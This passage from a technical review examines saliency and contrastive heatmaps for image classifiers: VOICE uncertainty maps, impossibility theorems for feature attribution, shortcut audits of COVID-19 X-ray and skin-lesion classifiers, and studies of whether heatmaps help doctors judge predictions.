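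If P and Q are the only classes with any probability, any probability P loses goes to Q, so the relative drop is twice the fall in P and adds no information. The relative drop can also miss evidence when the network is very confident, because a large change in the logits may barely move a probability of 0.999. The gap between the two logits doesn't have this problem. In the running example, removing the four cells in order reduces the gap by 1.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, which is the contrast map divided by four. Reporting both measures takes no extra runs of the network. The user should fix Q in advance and compare the result with that of masking the same number of random pixels.

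### VOICE and the variation among contrasts

A contrast map varies with the choice of Q, and *VOICE* (Variance of Induced Contrastive Explanations) treats this variation as the uncertainty of an explanation. It makes a contrast map for every class with a probability above 0.00001, then computes the variance of each pixel across these maps and scales the result to produce an uncertainty map.

The argument for it starts by splitting the variance of the network's output y, given a masked version S of the image, into two parts:

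V[y] = V[E(y | S)] + E[V(y | S)].

According to *VOICE*, ordinary masking tests address only the first part, because they check the prediction from the features the heatmap selected. The second part concerns the features left out. Testing every combination of these features is impractical, so the method uses contrastive maps as a shortcut to finding the ones that could change the prediction.

When the contrastive loss uses Q as the label, its Grad-CAM map, before negative values are removed, is the probability-weighted average of all the class maps minus the map for Q. That average is the same for every Q, so it does not affect the variance. The uncertainty map therefore shows how much the ordinary maps of the selected classes differ. For the spoonbill photograph, these maps are 0, 4, 0 and 8 for the flamingo and 0, 0, 0 and 4 for the crane, which gives variances of 0, 4, 0 and 4. The bill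 has no uncertainty because both maps are 0 there.

This result depends on which classes the program includes. If it also includes the spoonbill, whose probability is well above the threshold, the variance at the bill rises from 0 to 8, the highest of the four cells. The bill, which is the clearest evidence for the prediction, would then appear to be the least certain.

Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested the method on 500 ImageNet images with six networks and four explanation methods. They measured the overlap between the heatmap and the uncertainty map as a share of the total area the two cover. They also divided the uncertainty map's mean by its standard deviation and called this the signal-to-noise ratio. A high value on either measure should mean the explanation deserves less trust. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM.

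| Network | Overlap, correct predictions | Overlap, wrong predictions | Ratio, correct | Ratio, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.533 | 0.624 | 1.04 | 1.30 |
| VGG-16 | 0.394 | 0.523 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.589 | 0.786 | 1.15 | 1.46 |
| Swin transformer | 0.715 | 0.752 | 0.87 | 1.01 |

The ratio was higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones in all 24 combinations of network and method. The overlap was also higher for wrong predictions in all but two combinations, both using the Swin transformer. In one of these, with Grad-CAM++, the overlap was 0.211 for correct predictions and 0.181 for wrong ones. Prabhushankar and AlRegib attribute this to enlarging a 7 by 7 grid, which creates false overlap at low values. Raising the cut-off for what counts as highlighted from 0.1 to 0.4 made the overlap higher for wrong predictions, but only slightly (0.103, against 0.099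 for correct ones).

On distorted CIFAR-10 images, both measures mostly followed the log-likelihood, a standard measure of uncertainty that requires the correct labels. JPEG compression was the largest exception among the 19 distortions. In a single adversarial example, a tiny change made VGG-16 classify a bull-mastiff as a boxer. The Grad-CAM map still highlighted the dog, while the uncertainty map moved to the face of the cat beside it.

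These averages do not yet show that *VOICE* is a useful warning of mistakes. A network is usually less confident when it is wrong, so more classes pass the threshold and the set of maps changes. A fair comparison would test whether the two measures detect errors better than the largest class probability, which requires no heatmap. The overlap can't rank explanation methods either. On AlexNet it is 0.047 for guided backpropagation and 0.533 for Grad-CAM, mainly because guided backpropagation highlights very few pixels. A map that varies with Q may also be correct, since the right answer can depend on the rival class.

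### The limits of complete and linear attributions

Even a correctly computed heatmap may not answer the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat this as hypothesis testing. A user has two hypotheses about a network, such as "brightening this region raises the score" and "brightening it does not", and must choose between them using only the attribution. Someone who guesses "yes" at random 80 per cent of the time, regardless of the network, will be right in 80 per cent of the cases where the answer is yes and 20 per cent of those where it is no. These two rates add up to one for any such random guessing, so an informative method's rates must add up to more than one.

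The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear. Completeness means that the values add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that the attribution for the sum of two functions is the sum of their attributions. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used Shapley method, meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the networks form a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. Under these assumptions, the method can fail to improve on random guessing about the network's behaviour.

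Two small ReLU networks with one input show how this can happen:

f(x) = ReLU(x), and

h(x) = 4 × ReLU(x) − 6 × ReLU(x − 0.5).

Both f and h are 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so by completeness the attribution is 1 in both cases. But raising x slightly above 1 increases f at a rate of 1 and lowers h at a rate of 2, because h has already passed its peak. A user who sees only the attribution can't tell whether a larger input would raise or lower the output. The same problem can occur in a network with many inputs. Adding a function of one input alone that is zero at both ends of the path leaves every Integrated Gradients value unchanged, but it can reverse how the network responds to that input near the image.

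The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. The gradient answers this particular question correctly for very small changes, but this isn't guaranteed for larger ones. A complete and linear heatmap may still be useful, but the theorem shows that these two properties can't guarantee it, so the user needs evidence about the particular network and task. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, but it concerns what a user can infer from methods that already meet two such requirements.

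Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that simple brute-force queries of the network can outperform Integrated Gradients and SHAP once the user has defined a concrete task. One of their examples is finding out whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. A user can test this by adding the watermark to a random sample of pictures, running the network on both versions and counting how many labels change. If none of 100 labels changes, the true rate of change is below about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This result holds for that watermark and that kind of picture, regardless of how the network works internally.

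Testing an explanation by removing regions of the image takes a lot of computation when the user has no particular feature in mind. An image divided into 20 regions has more than a million combinations of regions to remove. The user can use a heatmap to choose which few to test first.

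## Using explanations to find errors in real classifiers

An audit looks for a classifier's repeated mistakes and the features that cause them. It is needed even when the classifier is highly accurate on test images from the same source as the training images, because the classifier may have learned a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the collected images but not in general, such as a camera setting or a hospital's lettering.

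### An audit in six steps

1. Collect the network's errors, its near ties and some of its confident correct predictions. The last group matters because a shortcut usually gives the right answer on images like the training ones.
2. Make a class map and a contrast map for each image, with the true class as Q for an error and the second-ranked class for a near tie.
3. Look for a region that recurs across the maps. Write down which feature the network might be using there and in which direction it should move the prediction.
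4. Alter that feature and leave the rest of the image alone. Remove it from images that have it and add it to images that don't.
5. Measure the change in the gap between the two logits on many images, and compare it with the effect of altering random patches of the same size.
6. Repeat the test on images from elsewhere.

We can try this on the running example by adding a fourth channel that responds to water, with a weight of 1 for spoonbill and 0 for the other two birds. A photograph of a flamingo standing in water has pooled values of 2 for body, 2 for legs, 0 for bill and 2 for water. The logits are 5 for spoonbill, 4 for flamingo and 2 for crane, so the network wrongly predicts "spoonbill" with a probability of 0.705. This is the same probability as for the real spoonbill, so we can't spot the error from the network's confidence.

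| Feature | Contribution to the spoonbill logit | Contribution to the spoonbill–flamingo gap |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 2 | 0 |
| Legs | 1 | −1 |
| Bill | 0 | 0 |
| Water | 2 | 2 |

In the class map, the water counts no more than the body, but in the contrast map it is the only evidence for the spoonbill. The auditor therefore hypothesises that water favours "spoonbill" over "flamingo", and can test this by replacing the water with sand. If the water channel falls to 0 and nothing else changes, the gap goes from 1 to −1 and the flamingo's probability rises from 0.26 to 0.67.

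A saliency map that highlights the water doesn't show whether the classifier is responding to the ripples, the colour or the bird's reflection. Only editing each one separately can distinguish them. A single edited picture is also weak evidence, because the sand that replaces the water may itself affect the classifier's output.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network of the same kind on similar data. The 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any systematic difference between the two sources predicted the label.

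The network lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from a hospital system in Valencia. Simpler networks did not close the gap. Counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease also did not close it, so a difference in what "positive" meant was not the cause either.

DeGrave and colleagues then made heatmaps with Expected Gradients, the version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. The team also trained an image generator to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and vice versa. It changed the opacity of the lungs, as real disease would, but it also added or removed letters and altered the borders. The generator learned from the two sets of images and not from the classifier,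 so its changes show what a classifier could have used. The classifiers assigned the altered images to the new class, so the changes together were enough to switch the prediction, but this test doesn't show which of them mattered.

To answer that question, the team edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive ones. The table gives the resulting change in the log-odds of COVID-19. The last column, calculated from the published p-values, shows how many of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect in the same direction.

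| Edit | Change in log-odds | Effect on the odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray gets the negative one's marker | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 |
| Negative X-ray gets the positive one's marker | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 700 | 4 |

These figures are strong evidence that the marker mattered more than almost any other patch in those individual X-rays, but they don't show how often it decided the prediction. The paper also says that path methods such as Expected Gradients are provably guaranteed to credit the important pixels and no others. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that such a guarantee reveals little about how the network responds to a change, so the edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps.

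Testing a classifier at another hospital can also miss shortcuts. Networks trained to recognise the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam still did so at new hospitals. If men make up a larger share of the positive cases at both the original and the new hospital, for example, a network that uses sex as a shortcut will look accurate at both.

Some shortcuts, such as an image's sharpness or contrast, have no location for a heatmap to mark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one irrelevant property of an image and checks whether they can separate positive from negative X-rays. The networks for sharpness and contrast could do this in COVIDx, a widely available collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the same difficulty in *Post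 hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to rely on planted signals and tested whether explanations would reveal these signals to a user who didn't know to look for them. The explanations mostly failed, especially when the signal was a blurred background. Some heatmaps also suggested a shortcut in networks that had none.

A developer can catch some of these problems before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes software that summarises a large collection of X-rays and picks out some for a person to check.

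### Skin-lesion classifiers

Heatmaps are poorly suited to skin lesions because a mole's colour, pigment pattern and texture all occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the mole doesn't show which of them the network used. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used counterfactual images to audit five classifiers that separate melanoma from harmless lookalikes: two smartphone apps, two academic networks and a network modelled on a competition winner. Their study, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, later appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023).

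For each classifier and each of two image collections, the team trained a generator to make two altered versions of a photograph, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Comparing the two versions with each other guards against being misled by changes the generator makes to every picture, since these appear in both. The team also modified the training so that the generator would change only attributes that affect the classifier's output. They discarded pairs that didn't get the intended predictions or had visible flaws.

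Two dermatologists then independently reviewed thousands of images in pairs, in random order and without knowing which version the classifier called malignant. For each pair, they said which version looked more like melanoma and listed the attributes that differed. Counting these attributes summarized the images in medical terms.

Darker pigmentation was the most frequent difference for all five classifiers, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The classifiers generally treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm, an academic network trained only on ordinary photographs, when it classified pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Other influences were less reassuring, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which can vary with camera and lighting.

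DeGrave and colleagues caution that an attribute that often differs between paired images doesn't necessarily have a large influence on the classifier. The count also depends on how many pictures the attribute applies to, which changes the generator tends to make, and how easily a dermatologist can see the change. A pair can differ in several ways at once. Colour balance is easy to test separately, since any photo editor can shift it without touching the lesion.

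An auditor could combine the methods of the two medical audits by using counts to choose the features and then editing them one at a time. The dermatologists' counts cover many images but don't separate the effects of different features. The X-ray edits do isolate one feature, but they cover few images.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

A common way to validate a medical heatmap is to check whether it highlights what an expert would mark. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared heatmaps from seven methods with radiologists' markings for ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and three others marked the same X-rays independently to show how well experts agree. The comparison used only X-rays in which the network had detected the finding, so the network's classification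 errors did not count against the heatmaps.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven. Even so, its hottest pixel fell inside the outline 29.4 per cent less often, on average, than the point the second group of radiologists chose. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 65.9 per cent. Localisation was worst for findings that were small, had complex shapes or occurred several times in one X-ray. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found a similar gap with newly trained networks. On 520 findings, the hottest pixel was inside the outline 57.5 per cent of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1 per cent for a vision transformer, compared with 88.8 per cent for radiologists.

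A heatmap can miss the relevant part of an image because the network uses the wrong evidence or because the heatmap misplaces the right evidence. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't distinguish between these causes. Their network recognised medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's hottest pixel was on the device only 35.7 per cent of the time. Covering the device and running the network again would help show which cause is responsible.

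A heatmap that highlights the correct area is not conclusive evidence either, because many findings tend to appear in the same part of the chest. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) averaged the outlines of collapsed lungs in its training and validation images and used that fixed map for every patient. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the fixed map scored 0.142, which matched or beat most of the heatmap methods. The best heatmap method scored 0.224, and a network trained on the outlines scored 0.404.

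Radiologists' gaze is an even weaker standard than the regions they mark. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021), one radiologist's gaze had a similarity score of 0.632 with the average of the others', and the best version of Grad-CAM reached 0.437. But radiologists all tend to look at the centre of an X-ray, and correcting for this reduced their agreement with each other to 0.028.

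### Spotting a wrong prediction from its heatmap

Hospitals often display a heatmap beside each prediction, hoping a doctor will notice when the network relied on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the heatmaps contain such warning signs. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then evaluated 303,768 decisions per network across that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the positive findings were wrong, depending on the network and the site.

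They measured a heatmap's plausibility by how strongly it concentrates on the chest:

enrichment = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers).

If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80 per cent of the heat, the enrichment is 1.6. Evenly spread heat gives an enrichment of 1. Enrichment was compared with the margin, which is the distance between the network's output and the threshold for reporting a finding. The table shows how well each signal separated the convolutional network's correct positive findings from its wrong ones. The last column gives the change when enrichment was added to a detector that already used the margin and the network's consistency on mirrored images.

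| Site | AUROC, margin | AUROC, enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

Enrichment was informative only in Hanoi, yet adding it worsened the detector most there. At the training hospital, predictions whose maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat such maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi, these predictions were less often wrong. Much of the difference probably came from the mix of findings at each site, because enrichment predicted errors at close to chance level for most individual findings.

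The result was poor because a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence for a disease, and that evidence lies in the chest just as real evidence does. Similarly, the map for the flamingo in water highlights the bird. The study tested only one summary of a heatmap and involved no doctors, so a trained reader might still notice something that enrichment misses.

The convolutional network also failed at Stanford because its decision threshold was wrong for the new hospital, a problem unrelated to location. Its sensitivity to fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4 per cent at the training hospital to 0.8 per cent, although it still ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.83. A small set of labelled local X-rays would have revealed the problem without a heatmap.

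### Whether explanations help people

Recent studies with doctors offer little support for heatmaps. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 physicians and medical students to rate several explanation formats from 1 to 5.

| Format | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
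| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box around the finding | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Box and written report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

The participants rated the heatmap lower than no explanation on everything except completeness. They also judged one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis in each format. Across all formats, half of the participants trusted the incorrect diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most wrong answers, but with the favourite format, a box with a report, 32 per cent of answers were still wrong and 20 per cent were partly wrong. Each format had only two cases, so the differences between formats may reflect the difficulty of the cases.

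The seven radiologists in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) complained that the heatmaps were too broad and sometimes in the wrong place. Five fully distrusted the network and the other two leaned towards distrust, which was justified if the maps or the network were poor. In *Co-Annotator* (2026), trainee doctors diagnosing an eye disease asked for two or three points of interest instead of a full heatmap. Their accuracy did not change significantly. After working with highlighted areas, one group made 4.4 correct diagnoses per minute on unaided images, compared with 2.9, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065).

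Contrastive maps have been better received. In *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, Wang, Wang and colleagues compare the network's features for a photograph with those for a slightly altered copy that favours Q. They showed 100 engineering students ten sets of ImageNet pictures with the network's prediction and three heatmaps for each. Students rated their confidence at 4.34 out of 5 with the contrastive maps and 4.02 with Grad-CAM, and 92 per cent said the contrast had increased their confidence in the network.

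The students already knew the prediction and judged how well each map convinced them of it. They weren't asked to tell right predictions from wrong ones, so the study measured how persuasive the maps were. In one of the paper's examples, the question is "Why flamingo, rather than spoonbill?" and the map of evidence for the flamingo emphasises the body, which, according to the paper, the two birds share. A viewer may find that map convincing even though it doesn't answer the question.

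In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations from Grad-CAM and other methods help people judge if a prediction is correct. The explanations made people trust predictions, including incorrect ones, but did not let them reliably tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Suppose a doctor accepts 85 per cent of a network's correct diagnoses and 40 per cent of its wrong ones, and that rejecting a wrong diagnosis leads to the right one. With a heatmap, the doctor becomes more trusting and accepts 95 and 80 per cent. These are the results for 100 patients:

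| | Network right for 80 patients | Network right for 60 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses accepted without a heatmap | 76 | 67 |
| Diagnoses accepted with a heatmap | 92 | 89 |
| Correct decisions without a heatmap | 80 | 75 |
| Correct decisions with a heatmap | 80 | 65 |

A study that measured trust would find a large benefit in both columns. A study that measured accuracy would find no effect in one column and harm in the other, but it would find a benefit if the network were right more than 80 per cent of the time. The same heatmap can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on how many wrong predictions the researchers include. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model. This is what one would expect if explanations mainly make people more likely to accept a model's predictions.

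Whether explanations help also depends on the reader's experience and the explanation's format. The title of *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues, limits its claim to non-specialists and correct advice. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), the experienced readers in that study did not benefit significantly from the explanations. The same paper describes a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image being read than with explanations based on typical examples. It also mentions evidence that people defer less to wrong advice when the software makes them think first.

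How much an explanation helps also depends on the type of error. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), 1,150 people studied explanations and then predicted a classifier's output on new images. Heatmaps helped them predict the output when the classifier used the background to tell huskies from wolves, but not on a set of ImageNet photographs. A background shortcut is visible, has a location and recurs across images, so people can learn it from a few examples.

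Heatmaps can be useful in an audit but disappointing when shown with a single prediction. An auditor can compare hundreds of maps, edit the images and easily discard a wrong hypothesis, whereas a doctor with one patient has one map, can't rerun the network on an altered X-ray and has to decide whether to believe the map. A study meant to support clinical use should therefore record each doctor's diagnosis before and after the explanation appears, include wrong predictions about as often as they occur in practice, and report separately how often doctors accept right and wrong predictions.
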